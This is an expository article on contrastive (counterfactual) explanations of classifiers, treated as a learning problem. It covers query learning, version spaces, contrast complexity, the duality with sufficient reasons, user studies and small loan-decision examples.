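# Contrastive explanations of classifiers as a learning problem: how many contrasts identify a model

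## What is a contrastive explanation, and how does it become a learning problem?

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every input it may receive. For example, it may label a loan application "approve" or "refuse". A contrastive explanation of an input's label presents a similar input that has a different label. Much of the machine-learning literature calls this second input a counterfactual, following Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, and the applicant learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it.

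Contrastive explanations are meant to help the person who receives them, but they are also data about the classifier. Someone who collects enough of them may be able to work out the classifier's whole rule. How many are enough is a question for learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many examples or questions a learner needs.

### A small loan classifier

Suppose a bank records three yes/no facts about each applicant: whether she has a steady job, whether she has savings, and whether she has a guarantor who will repay the loan if she cannot. The bank approves anyone with a guarantor, and anyone who has both a job and savings. Three digits, each 1 for yes or 0 for no, describe an applicant, so there are eight possible applicants.

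| Job | Savings | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

The logical form of the rule, without the loan story, comes from Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*.

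Applicant 100 has a job but neither savings nor a guarantor, and the bank refuses her a loan. Three other applicants differ from her in exactly one fact. One of them, 000, is also refused. The other two, 110 and 101, get the loan, so "you would have got the loan if you had had savings" is a correct contrastive explanation, and so is the same sentence with "a guarantor" in place of "savings". Applicant 111 also gets the loan, but citing her would suggest two changes when one is enough. In the strict sense, a contrast is a nearest input with a different label, and there may be more than one. Ignatiev and colleagues distinguish an explanation that covers all the contrasts from one that needs only a single witness, which is the kind a refused applicant usually gets.

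### Inputs, distances and concepts

"Nearest" depends on a choice of distance. For bit strings, the usual choice is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use it to make the applicant's question precise by asking whether changing at most *k* features can change the label. For applicant 100, the answer is yes even for *k* = 1.

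Incomes and ages are numbers, and for numbers there are several distances in common use. If two applicants differ by 3 in one feature, by 4 in another and in nothing else, then

- the l1 distance adds up the differences and gives 7;
- the l2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(3² + 4²) = 5;
- the l-infinity distance takes the largest single difference, 4.

The l1 distance between strings of bits is the Hamming distance. The l-infinity distance between any two different strings is 1, so under it all inputs with a different label are equally near, and each counts as nearest. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, show that their bound on the number of contrasts needed to recover a linear classifier also depends on which distance the explainer minimises.

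Learning theory identifies a yes/no classifier with the set of inputs it labels 1, called a concept. The bank's concept is {001, 011, 101, 110, 111}. A concept class is the set of concepts the learner considers possible, given what the learner knows beforehand. A learner who knows nothing about the bank must consider all 2⁸ = 256 ways of labelling the eight applicants. If the learner knows that gaining a job, savings or a guarantor never turns an approval into a rejection, only 20 concepts remain.

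The explanation given to applicant 100 narrows both classes. In the larger class, her refusal leaves 128 of the 256 concepts, and learning that 110 would have got the loan leaves 64. In the smaller class, the refusal cuts 20 concepts to 14 and the contrast cuts 14 to 8. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) describe explanations in general similarly in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start from the classifiers a user finds plausible, rule out those that disagree with the prediction, then rule out those for which the explanation would be wrong, and ask how much the explanation has added to the prediction.

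### Learning by asking questions

The standard framework for counting such steps comes from *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988). A learner tries to identify an unknown concept from a known class by choosing questions to put to an oracle, an idealised source of correct answers. The framework counts the questions the learner needs in the worst case, over all concepts in the class and all permitted replies, and leaves out the computation the learner does between questions.

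A label query asks for the label of one chosen input ("would 011 get the loan?"). Angluin calls this a membership query because it asks whether the input is a member of the concept. An equivalence query proposes a complete concept, and the oracle either confirms it or returns a counterexample, an input that the proposal labels incorrectly. If the learner proposes that the bank approves exactly the applicants with a guarantor, the oracle must return 110, the only applicant the proposal gets wrong. When there are several counterexamples, the oracle may return any of them, and a learning method counts as successful only if it works whichever one is returned. A counterexample refutes a guess about the whole rule, whereas a contrast belongs to a particular input and requires no guess.

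The concepts consistent with every answer so far make up the version space. Exact identification means shrinking the version space to the one true concept. Angluin requires the learner to eventually stop and name a concept. It gets one guess, which must be right on every input.

A label query yields one bit, so *k* queries can distinguish at most 2ᵏ concepts. The 20 concepts in the smaller loan class therefore need at least five label queries, since four can distinguish at most 16. The full class of 256 needs a query for each of the eight applicants, because one applicant's label gives no information about another's.

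Learners often need far more questions than this minimum. In Angluin's example, the inputs are the strings of *n* bits, and each concept contains exactly one of them. Suppose the oracle answers "no" to every label query for as long as that is consistent with some concept. Each "no" eliminates only one string, so the learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 questions. For *n* = 20 that is more than a million, although 20 bits are enough to write down the answer.

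Equivalence queries do no better here if the learner may propose only concepts from the class, because the oracle can return the proposed string itself as the counterexample, which eliminates only that string. If the learner may also propose the empty set, the only possible counterexample is the hidden string, so one query identifies it. This is a special case of a strategy that Angluin analyses for any finite class of *N* concepts. The learner gives each input the label that the majority of the version space gives it. Any counterexample then eliminates at least half of the version space, so about log₂ *N* queries suffice. The lock takes only one query because the reply contains an input, as a contrast does, and an input of *n* bits can carry far more information than a yes or a no.

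### Finding a threshold by halving

Label queries are efficient when each answer can rule out half of the remaining candidates. Suppose a bank approves any loan up to a secret limit θ, with amounts scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier labels a loan of amount *x* with 1 if *x* ≤ θ and with 0 otherwise, and the concept class contains one such rule for every θ between 0 and 1.

Suppose the true limit θ is 0.3. The learner first asks about the midpoint, 0.5, and gets label 0, so θ lies below 0.5. It then asks about 0.25 and gets label 1, so θ lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The next two questions, 0.375 and 0.3125, both get label 0. After these four questions, the version space is the interval from 0.25 to 0.3125, which has length 1/16. In general, its length after *t* questions is 2⁻ᵗ.

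An interval of positive length remains after any number of label queries, so they never guarantee exact identification of θ, and the sensible goal is to approximate it. The error of a guess is the share of inputs that it labels wrongly, and a version space approximates the truth to error ε when every concept still in it has error at most ε. Two thresholds disagree only on the inputs between them, so with all inputs weighted equally the error is the distance from the guess to θ. The learner can stop once 2⁻ᵗ ≤ ε, which takes log₂(1/ε) questions, rounded up. Guaranteeing an error of at most one in a thousand takes ten questions. (A learner that only has to name one good guess can name the midpoint of the remaining interval and save a question.) No other choice of questions beats halving in the worst case, because the oracle can always give the reply that leaves the longer piece. *Learning Half-Spaces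 from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (Alavi Razavi Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) uses halving as the baseline for measuring what contrasts add for thresholds.

The same method works on a finite list of points. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, note that a learner can find the labels of *n* points on a line with at most log₂ *n* + 2 label queries. Two queries are for the end points, and the rest repeatedly halve the stretch between a point labelled 1 and a point labelled 0.

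They also note that the advantage disappears in the plane when the rule approves everything on one side of a straight line. Although this is one of the simplest classes of rules in use, the learner must ask about essentially every point in the worst case. Suppose the *n* points lie on a circle. For each point, there is a line that separates it from all the others, and there is also a line that misses the circle altogether. If the oracle keeps answering 0, any point the learner has not yet asked about may still be the only one with label 1.

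One remedy is to let the learner ask for more than a label. If it can ask any question, the problem becomes trivial, because it can split the version space in half and ask which half contains the true classifier. Kane and colleagues stress that somebody has to be able to answer the questions, so they settle for asking which of two inputs lies closer to the boundary between the labels. Contrasts are another candidate, and an attractive one because explanation software already produces them, or something close to them.

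Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025) turned this into a learning problem in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*. In a contrast query, the learner submits an input and receives its label together with a nearest contrast. The contrast complexity of a concept class is the smallest number of contrast queries that is always enough to fix the label of every input, whichever concept in the class is the true one. This number varies widely between classes. Mansouri and colleagues give some classes for which a single query is enough, and others for which the contrasts save at most one query compared with labels alone.

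### When are the answers enough?

The contrast complexity sets a demanding standard, and most people who receive an explanation want less. Applicant 100 may need only one contrast. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help a person understand a decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change. None of these uses requires her to know how the bank treats anyone else. Her explanation is a true statement about two inputs, and it explains her refusal even though 64 rules remain possible if she knows nothing else about the bank.

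People do read more into such statements. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine an applicant aged 32 with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn a little more, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that a higher income will not hurt her application and that being two years older will not matter. She may also suppose that similar applicants would get similar advice. But the contrast only guarantees approval for a person of 32 with an income of $50,000 and exactly $14,000 in the bank. Her assumptions are predictions about other inputs, and they need either more answers or prior knowledge of the kind that cut 256 loan rules to 20.

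Predicting the labels of most inputs can still take far fewer labelled inputs than identifying the rule. In the example of the lock with one key, with *n* = 20 and all strings weighted equally, a learner that asks nothing and names a string at random is wrong on at most two inputs in a million, even though it has almost certainly not found the key. Exact identification takes over a million label queries. Angluin treats a harder version, in which the learner sees randomly drawn inputs with their labels, and the error is the chance of a wrong label on a further draw from the same unknown distribution. The learner must reach error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, which is called probably approximately correct identification. For this class, the number of draws needed grows only in proportion to *n*, while the number of queries needed for exact identification doubles with every added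 bit.

Identifying the model means knowing the label it gives every input, including rare ones, but not how it works inside. Otto and colleagues point out that different parameters can describe the same linear boundary, because multiplying all the weights and the cut-off by the same positive number changes no labels. Queries about labels and contrasts cannot distinguish between such descriptions, and for most purposes they don't need to. A competitor who can reproduce every decision has a working copy of the bank's model. Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals partly because a bank could give them without disclosing its algorithm. That is true of a single explanation but may not be true of a collection of them.

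## Why explain a decision by the nearest input that is labelled differently?

A bank could explain a refusal by publishing its formula or by listing every fact that counted against the applicant. The case for giving her a contrast instead starts from the question she is probably asking. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that many requests for explanation have the form "why P rather than Q?", where P, the "fact", is what happened and Q, the "foil", is an alternative that did not. The answer depends on the foil. When Lipton asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor, the boy replied that he was full. That explains why he threw the food rather than eating it, but Lipton wanted to know why he threw it rather than leaving it on his plate.

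A contrastive question can have a good answer even when nobody can fully explain the fact on its own. In another of Lipton's examples, Jones has paresis, a late complication that most people with syphilis never develop. His syphilis is a poor explanation of why he has paresis, but a good explanation of why he has it rather than Smith, who never had syphilis. Lipton requires the answer to cite a difference, meaning a cause in one case that has no counterpart in the other.

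Tim Miller brought this work to computer scientists in a survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Miller concluded that people usually want to know why P happened instead of Q, often without saying what Q is, and that they expect one or two causes rather than all of them. In *Contrastive Explanation: A Structural-Model Approach* (2021), Miller separated questions about another outcome in the same situation ("why did you refuse me rather than approve me?") from questions about two actual cases ("why did you refuse me but approve my neighbour?"). With a yes/no classifier, the foil can only be the other label, but the explainer still has to choose which input to compare with.

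The psychological evidence that people think in contrasts is mixed. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite an experiment in which people reflecting on an imagined bad event spontaneously came up with twice as many causal explanations as thoughts about how things might have gone otherwise. People who ask contrastive questions may still be content with a causal answer.

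### Why the nearest one?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell turned the contrastive question into a search for the smallest change to a person's data that would have led to the outcome she wanted. They proposed using this change to explain an automated decision, and described the result as the "closest possible world" in which the decision is different.

The appeal to nearness comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. They hold that "if A had been true, B would have been true" is true when B holds in the worlds most like ours in which A holds. Ignatiev and colleagues apply this to classifiers by treating inputs as worlds and measuring likeness by Hamming distance. Take applicant 100 from the first bank, who has a job but no savings and no guarantor. "If you had had savings, you would have got the loan" is a claim about applicant 110, who differs from her only in having savings,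 and not about applicant 010, who has savings but no job and is refused. Without closeness, the sentence would have no definite truth value, since some applicants with savings get the loan and others don't.

Choosing the nearest contrast also removes irrelevant differences. If applicant 100 were compared with 111, who has both savings and a guarantor, she could not tell whether she needed both. Every difference in a Hamming-nearest contrast is needed, given the others, because if she could undo one and keep the new label, the result would be a nearer contrast. This is essentially what Lipton's rule requires.

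The practical reason is effort. A small change is usually easier to make than a large one, although that depends on what "small" means.

### Points and feature sets

A contrastive explanation can describe a complete input with another label ("You would have got the loan as applicant 110") or name a set of features ("Your savings made the difference"). A contrastive feature set is a set of features whose change can alter the label, and it is minimal in the sense that no feature can be dropped from it. A set of two features can therefore be minimal even when some other set has only one.

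With yes/no features, the set of features that change is enough to determine the differently labelled input, since each feature has only one other value. With numeric features, the set leaves out how much each one changes, so "your income" does not tell an applicant how much more she needs to earn. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, call such sets "of no use to a human user" when features have more than two values. That seems too harsh, because someone who suspects the bank of using her postcode would learn a good deal from seeing it in the set.

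Another advantage of feature sets is their exact relation to sufficient reasons, which explain why an input received its label. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of the input's feature values that fixes the label whatever values the other features take.

A second bank uses label 1 for refusals. It records whether an applicant has an unpaid debt (*x*₁), has no savings (*x*₂) and has no guarantor (*x*₃). It refuses her when *x*₁ and (*x*₂ or *x*₃) holds, meaning that she is in debt and lacks savings, a guarantor or both. Applicant 111 is in debt and has neither savings nor a guarantor, so the bank refuses her.

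- If she pays off the debt, she becomes 011 and gets the loan, so {1} is a contrastive feature set.
- If she acquires only savings (101) or only a guarantor (110), the bank still refuses her. With both, she becomes 100 and gets the loan, so {2,3} is also a contrastive feature set.
- Debt and no savings are enough for a refusal whatever her position on guarantors, so {1,2} is a sufficient reason. By the same argument, so is {1,3}.

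There are no others of either kind. Debt alone is not enough for a refusal, since the bank approves 100. Lacking both safeguards is not enough either, since the bank approves 011.

A hitting set of a family of sets contains at least one member of each set in the family. To hit both {1} and {2,3}, a set needs feature 1 and either feature 2 or 3, so the minimal hitting sets are {1,2} and {1,3}, which are the sufficient reasons. The minimal hitting sets of {1,2} and {1,3} are in turn {1} and {2,3}, the contrastive feature sets.

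*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves this duality for classifiers in general, using an older result about inconsistent logical formulas. The duality also has a short direct proof. Fixing the features in a set *S* guarantees the label of an input *x* exactly when every input with another label differs from *x* somewhere in *S*. Equivalently, *S* hits every contrastive feature set, so the sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that do so. In the other direction, changing the features in a set *C* can alter the label exactly when the features outside *C* do not guarantee it. In that case no sufficient reason lies wholly outside *C*, so *C* hits every sufficient reason.

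Contrastive sets and sufficient reasons therefore involve the same features. If a feature belongs to a contrastive set, removing it leaves a set that shares no feature with some sufficient reason, and that sufficient reason must contain the removed feature. The same argument shows that every feature in a sufficient reason belongs to some contrastive set, so anyone who had all the contrastive sets would know every fact that mattered to the decision.

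A single nearest contrast gives much less information. For applicant 111 at the second bank, the only Hamming-nearest contrast is 011, which reveals {1}. She learns that paying off the debt would get her the loan, and that every sufficient reason for her refusal includes the debt. She does not learn that savings and a guarantor together would also have been enough, which may be the only option open to her. Asking for all the nearest contrasts would not help, because that option takes two changes and the nearest contrast takes one.

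A complete list is also not always practical. Suppose a classifier has 20 yes/no features arranged in ten pairs, and gives label 1 when every pair contains at least one 1. The all-1s input has ten contrastive feature sets, one for each pair. It has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sufficient reasons, because each takes one feature from every pair. If the classifier instead gives label 1 when both features in at least one pair are 1, the same input has ten sufficient reasons and 1,024 contrastive feature sets.

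Some questions about sufficient reasons remain hard to compute even when every contrastive set is known. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, measure a feature's importance by the share of sufficient reasons that contain it. For applicant 111, the debt scores 1 and the two missing safeguards score ½ each. The contrastive sets fully determine each feature's share, but Yu and colleagues prove that computing it from a given list of those sets is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast method, even when every set on the list has only two features.

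### Properties that cannot hold together

An explanation may leave out several things a person might want from it, such as the route that applicant 111 never hears about. Amgoud and Cooper investigate which of these things an explainer can provide together. They treat an explainer as a function that takes a classifier and an input and returns sets of feature values, and they state nine axioms, each a property that one might want the function to have. Five of them matter most for nearest contrasts.

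| Axiom | What it requires | Do nearest contrasts satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Every input gets at least one explanation | Yes |
| Novelty | An explanation lists only values that the input does not already have | Yes |
| Weak validity | Putting those values into the input changes its label | Yes |
| Strong validity | Every input with those values has a label other than the one being explained | Not in general |
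| Equivalence | All inputs with the same label get the same explanations | Not in general |

(Success assumes that the classifier uses at least two labels.) Amgoud and Cooper identify seven combinations of axioms that no explainer can satisfy.

One of the seven combines success, novelty and strong validity. A third bank shows why it fails. This bank approves applicants who have both a job and savings, and no one else. Suppose an applicant has a job but no savings. "Savings" alone does not guarantee approval, because the bank refuses people with savings and no job. "A job and savings" does guarantee it, but she already has a job, so mentioning the job would violate novelty. The explainer must therefore give her no explanation, repeat a fact about her, or give advice that holds only in her present circumstances, which is what a nearest contrast provides.

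Equivalence fails for a different reason. Suppose a classifier gives label 1 to 00 and 11, and label 0 to 01 and 10. Under equivalence, 00 and 11 must get the same explanations. Novelty then excludes 0 in either position, because 00 already has it, and 1 in either position, because 11 already has it. Only the empty explanation remains, and the non-triviality axiom rules that out. No list of changes can work for every input with the same label, so an explainer that lists changes has to treat inputs individually.

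These results apply to most existing software. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all published explainers, including that of Wachter and colleagues, return sets that satisfy novelty and weak validity. The choice of distance only affects how those sets are ranked. A better distance may therefore produce a more helpful contrast, but as long as every input gets an explanation, it cannot make the contrast a guarantee about other inputs.

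Ignatiev and colleagues give up novelty to recover a guarantee. Their conjunctive counterfactual explanation states which features to change and which to keep, and the remaining features can take any value. For applicant 100 at the first bank, one such explanation is "get savings and keep your job, and a guarantor makes no difference". Another is "get a guarantor, and nothing else matters".

The construction first finds a contrastive feature set, here {savings}, and an input where changing those features leads to approval, here 110. It then looks for a sufficient reason for that approval that includes the changed feature. In this example, the reason is having a job and savings. The applicant must keep the other features in the sufficient reason, here the job. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that such a sufficient reason always exists.

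The guarantee makes the explanation longer, so a person who wants advice that still works when other things in her life change has a good deal more to read. Across 3,755 predictions by tree ensembles (classifiers that add up the scores of many small decision trees) on 21 public datasets, explanations on average changed about two features, held about eight more fixed, and left 58% of the features free. For small neural networks trained on the same data, the explanations also changed about two features but held about twenty fixed.

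### Ties, distances and advice nobody can follow

Several inputs may tie for nearest, and then the explainer decides which one the applicant sees. Applicant 100 could hear about savings or about a guarantor, and a bank that sells guarantees might prefer to mention the guarantor. Ties are common in practice. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list all the Hamming-nearest contrasts for their tree ensembles, counting values that the trees do not distinguish as one. The search exceeded its five-minute limit in 428 of the 3,755 cases. In the others, the number of nearest contrasts ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19.

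One reply is to give all the nearest contrasts, joined by "or". This is readable for two alternatives, such as "savings or a guarantor", but not for nineteen. Naming only the sets of features to change, without their new values, can shorten the list. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) describes a classifier with five features that each take the value 0, 1 or 2. It labels an input "plus" if the third feature is not 1 and the first two are not both 1, and "minus" otherwise. The input 11111 gets "minus". Turning this into "plus" requires changing the third feature and either the first or the second. Each changed feature has two possible new values, so there are eight nearest contrasts, but only two contrastive feature sets, {1,3} and {2,3}.

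In the learning problem, the worst-case rule also applies when several contrasts are tied for nearest, so a bound on the number of contrast queries has to hold even if the oracle always picks the one that helps the learner least.

A more serious objection to distance is that the choice of distance can change which input is nearest, even when the bank's classifier and the applicant stay the same. Suppose a refused applicant would get the loan if she earned £1,000 more, or if she had lived at her address for two more years. If the explainer measures income in pounds and adds up the differences, the distances are 1,000 and 2, so the longer residence is nearer. If it measures income in thousands of pounds, the distances are 1 and 2, so the higher income is nearer.

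Wachter and colleagues removed this dependence on units by dividing each difference by the feature's median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values from the median. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), by Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan, criticises this kind of repair for assuming that the spread of values in the data is enough to make features comparable. Wide variation in incomes across a population does not make it easy for this applicant to earn more.

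The choice also affects how many features a contrast changes. Ignatiev and colleagues ran the method of Wachter and colleagues, which minimises a scaled l1 distance, on the same tree ensembles. Its contrasts changed a median of 16 features, whereas the minimal feature sets had a median size of one. (Some of that gap may come from the software, which aimed for a probability of 1 for the new label and so had a reason to move further than necessary.)

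In a pilot study with 20 crowd-workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) found that in 63.81% of cases people preferred the contrast that proximity would have selected. The paper's model of how users weigh up the changes predicted the preferred contrast with 84.37% accuracy. The sample is small, but the result suggests fitting the distance to the person instead of abandoning the idea of a nearest contrast. A contrast may also not be better just because it makes fewer changes. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analyses ratings by 206 people and finds that more detailed explanations did not necessarily satisfy them less.

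Someone trying to reconstruct the classifier can draw correct conclusions from a contrast under any distance, provided she knows which one the explainer uses. The choice of distance does affect how much she can conclude.

Some contrasts are useless as advice because the applicant cannot act on them, such as one that requires her to be ten years younger. Barocas and colleagues point out that even a change that sounds possible may not correspond to any particular action, and that an action may affect other features too. For example, an applicant who raises her income by changing jobs also resets her time with her employer, which the bank may count against her.

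The usual reply is to search only among the features that a person can change. At the second bank, this even reveals the hidden route. If applicant 111 cannot pay off her debt, the nearest contrast that leaves her debt unchanged is 100, in which she has savings and a guarantor. But if she cannot find a guarantor either, no contrast remains. Amgoud and Cooper note this drawback, which in their terms is a failure of "success".

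The restriction also discards information. A contrast that differs from an applicant only in sex gives her nothing to act on, but it is strong evidence for a discrimination complaint, and it is as useful as any other contrast to a competitor who wants to copy the model. A contrast's value as advice is largely separate from its value as data, and the learning problem concerns only its value as data.

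### Do contrasts help people predict a model's decisions?

If contrasts carry information about a classifier, people who have seen some should be better at predicting its other decisions. Researchers have seldom checked whether they are. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any test with users.

In their own experiment, one of the more careful ones, they showed 127 people recruited online a simulated app that judged whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: units drunk, body weight, length of the drinking period, sex, and whether the stomach was full or empty. In a training phase, participants predicted the app's verdict on 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each one. With the answer, 41 participants also saw a contrast, for example that 3 units rather than 4 would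 have kept John under the limit. Another 43 saw a causal explanation ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and the remaining 43 saw only the answer. All participants then predicted the verdict on 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

Over both phases, the contrast group was right 63.6% of the time and the group that saw only verdicts 59.0%, a statistically significant difference. The causal group scored 61.4%, which did not differ significantly from either. The benefit of contrasts was small, fewer than four extra correct answers in eighty. People also found contrasts more satisfying and more trustworthy than causal explanations, but not significantly more so than verdicts alone.

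In this experiment, Warren and colleagues chose one feature for each case and moved it in fixed steps, such as 15 kg or one unit of alcohol, until the verdict changed. The resulting contrasts were not nearest contrasts in the strict sense, because a different feature might have needed a smaller change.

A newer and larger experiment found no such gain. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of a model that used ten features. Each participant saw the model's estimates with either no explanation, scores for the importance of each feature, a nearest contrast, or a contrast that gave a range of values for each feature. The contrasts showed what would have to change for the model to value the house at 50,000 less. After estimating the prices of 20 houses with the model's help, participants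 predicted the model's estimates for 20 more. The four groups did not differ significantly in these predictions. Ranges did help people judge the true price while they could see the model's estimate, but that is a different skill from predicting the estimate.

The two results can both be right, because predicting one of two verdicts from five features is easier than predicting a price from ten. Contrasts did not give people anything close to a working copy of the model in either experiment. But the drink-driving contrasts contained more information than the participants extracted. Each one located the boundary between "over" and "under" to within a single step of one feature, and a learner who knew the form of the app's formula could have combined forty such facts far more effectively than a person answering from memory.

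## What does a learner gain from one contrast?

A contrast query gives the learner the labels of two inputs instead of one. If the learner also knows that the oracle always returns a nearest contrast, it can infer that every input closer to the query than the contrast has the query's label, because otherwise the oracle would have returned one of those closer inputs.

These implied labels can far outnumber the two in the reply. Suppose the inputs are strings of 20 bits, and the nearest contrast to a query differs from it in five positions. There are 20 strings that differ from the query in one position, 190 that differ in two, 1,140 in three and 4,845 in four. Counting the query itself, 6,196 strings have the same label. Mansouri and colleagues point out that a machine-learning system could get extra training data this way, by giving the query's label to every data point that is nearer to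 the query than the contrast is.

When the contrast is only one step away, no other string is nearer, so the contrast implies no other labels. This happened with applicant 100 at the first bank. The learner heard that applicant 110 would have got the loan, which cut the number of possible rules from 128 to 64. A label query about 110 would have done the same.

### The protocol

In Mansouri and colleagues' model, a learner can use both the stated and the implied labels. The version space starts as the whole concept class, and each round has three steps.

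1. The learner submits an input *x*.
2. The oracle returns the label of *x*, together with an input *x*′ from the contrast set and the label of *x*′. If the contrast set is empty, the oracle reports that there is no contrast.
3. The learner removes from the version space every concept under which the oracle could not have given this reply.

The contrast set CS(*x*, *C*) contains the inputs that the oracle may return for query *x* if *C* is the true concept. The learner does not know which concept is true, but it knows the contrast set for every *x* and *C*, so it can test each candidate *C* against the oracle's reply. If the oracle returns a contrast *x*′, the learner keeps *C* if *C* gives *x* and *x*′ the labels in the reply and *x*′ belongs to CS(*x*, *C*). If the oracle reports no contrast, the learner keeps *C* if *C* gives *x* the right label and CS(*x*, *C*) is empty.

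An ordinary version space depends only on labels. With contrastive explanations, the learner can also rule out a concept that agrees with every label it has seen, if the oracle would have returned a different input under that concept.

As with ties, the worst-case count assumes the least helpful choice from the contrast set. An earlier paper, *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples* (2021), instead models a teacher that chooses examples to guide the learner. The learner's query limits which examples the teacher may show, for instance to similar inputs with the opposite label. A low count in that model depends on the teacher choosing helpful examples.

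### One query on three bits

A small class of classifiers shows how much the implied labels can add. Suppose a classifier has three yes/no features, and the learner knows that it gives label 1 exactly when every feature on some list is 1. The third bank, which approved applicants with both a job and savings, used such a rule. Mansouri and colleagues call these "and" rules monotone monomials. There are eight possible lists, including the empty one, which gives every input label 1.

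The learner submits 000. If the list is empty, the label is 1 and no contrast exists. Otherwise the label is 0, and the input with label 1 that is nearest in Hamming distance has 1s in exactly the listed positions, because every listed feature has to change and no other feature does.

| True rule | Reply to 000 | Rules that fit the labels in the reply | Rules left after using implied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
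| always 1 | label 1, no contrast | always 1 | always 1 |
| *x*₁ | label 0, contrast 100 | *x*₁ | *x*₁ |
| *x*₂ | label 0, contrast 010 | *x*₂ | *x*₂ |
| *x*₃ | label 0, contrast 001 | *x*₃ | *x*₃ |
| *x*₁ and *x*₂ | label 0, contrast 110 | *x*₁; *x*₂; *x*₁ and *x*₂ | *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
| *x*₁ and *x*₃ | label 0, contrast 101 | *x*₁; *x*₃; *x*₁ and *x*₃ | *x*₁ and *x*₃ |
| *x*₂ and *x*₃ | label 0, contrast 011 | *x*₂; *x*₃; *x*₂ and *x*₃ | *x*₂ and *x*₃ |
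| *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ | label 0, contrast 111 | all except "always 1" | *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ |

If the oracle replies with 110, the rule must be one of the three that give 110 the label 1 and 000 the label 0. It can't be *x*₁ alone, because 100 would then also have label 1, and the oracle would have returned it as only one step from 000. The same argument with 010 rules out *x*₂, which leaves only the third rule. In the same way, one contrast query identifies any of the eight rules. Label queries would take three, since two can distinguish at most four rules.

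The learner has to choose its query well. All eight rules give 111 the label 1, so that label rules none of them out. If the oracle returns 011 as the contrast, the learner can conclude that the first feature is on the list, but four rules remain. The contrast differs from 111 in only one feature, so it implies no further labels.

The query 111 can also produce ties. If the true rule is "*x*₁ and *x*₂", the oracle may return 011 or 101. If the learner knew that the oracle always changes the leftmost feature it can, the reply 101 would show that the second feature is on the list and the first is not, leaving two possible rules instead of four. In general, Mansouri and colleagues observe that shrinking contrast sets without emptying any never increases the number of queries a learner needs.

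### Letting the learner choose the range

In the minimum-distance model of Mansouri and colleagues, the contrast set contains exactly the nearest inputs with a different label. The contrast complexity of a class is the number of contrasts needed in this model, in the worst case, to identify a classifier from the class.

Numeric inputs need a small adjustment because a nearest contrast may not exist. If the bank's lending limit is 0.3 and the query is 0.1, the refused amount 0.31 is near, 0.301 is nearer, and so on without end. The oracle may therefore return 0.3, the point these amounts approach, even though it has the same label as the query.

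In the proximity model, the learner names a radius *r* along with its input. The oracle may return any differently labelled input within distance *r*, or it reports that there are none. An explainer who can find contrasts but cannot prove that they are nearest could still answer many such queries. The learner gets implied labels only when the oracle reports that there are none, because every input within the radius then shares the query's label.

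On three bits, suppose the learner submits 000 with radius 2 and gets 110. All three rules that fit the labels remain possible, because this oracle may return 110 rather than 100 under the rule *x*₁. A second query for 000, with radius 1, separates them. The oracle must return 100 if the rule is *x*₁ and 010 if it is *x*₂, and it finds nothing if the rule is "*x*₁ and *x*₂". Every other reply to the first query also leaves at most three rules, which the same second query separates. Two proximity queries are therefore always enough to identify which of the eight rules is correct, but no choice of input and radius makes one query always enough.

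The three kinds of query therefore cost one, two and three questions on this class. Mansouri and colleagues prove that they always come in this order, apart from ties:

minimum-distance queries ≤ proximity queries ≤ label queries.

Proximity queries are never worse than label queries because the learner can ignore the contrasts. Minimum-distance queries are never worse than proximity queries because any learner that works with proximity queries can use nearest contrasts instead. When it asks about *x* with radius *r*, the nearest contrast to *x* is a valid reply if it lies within *r*. Otherwise, the correct reply is that no contrast is in range.

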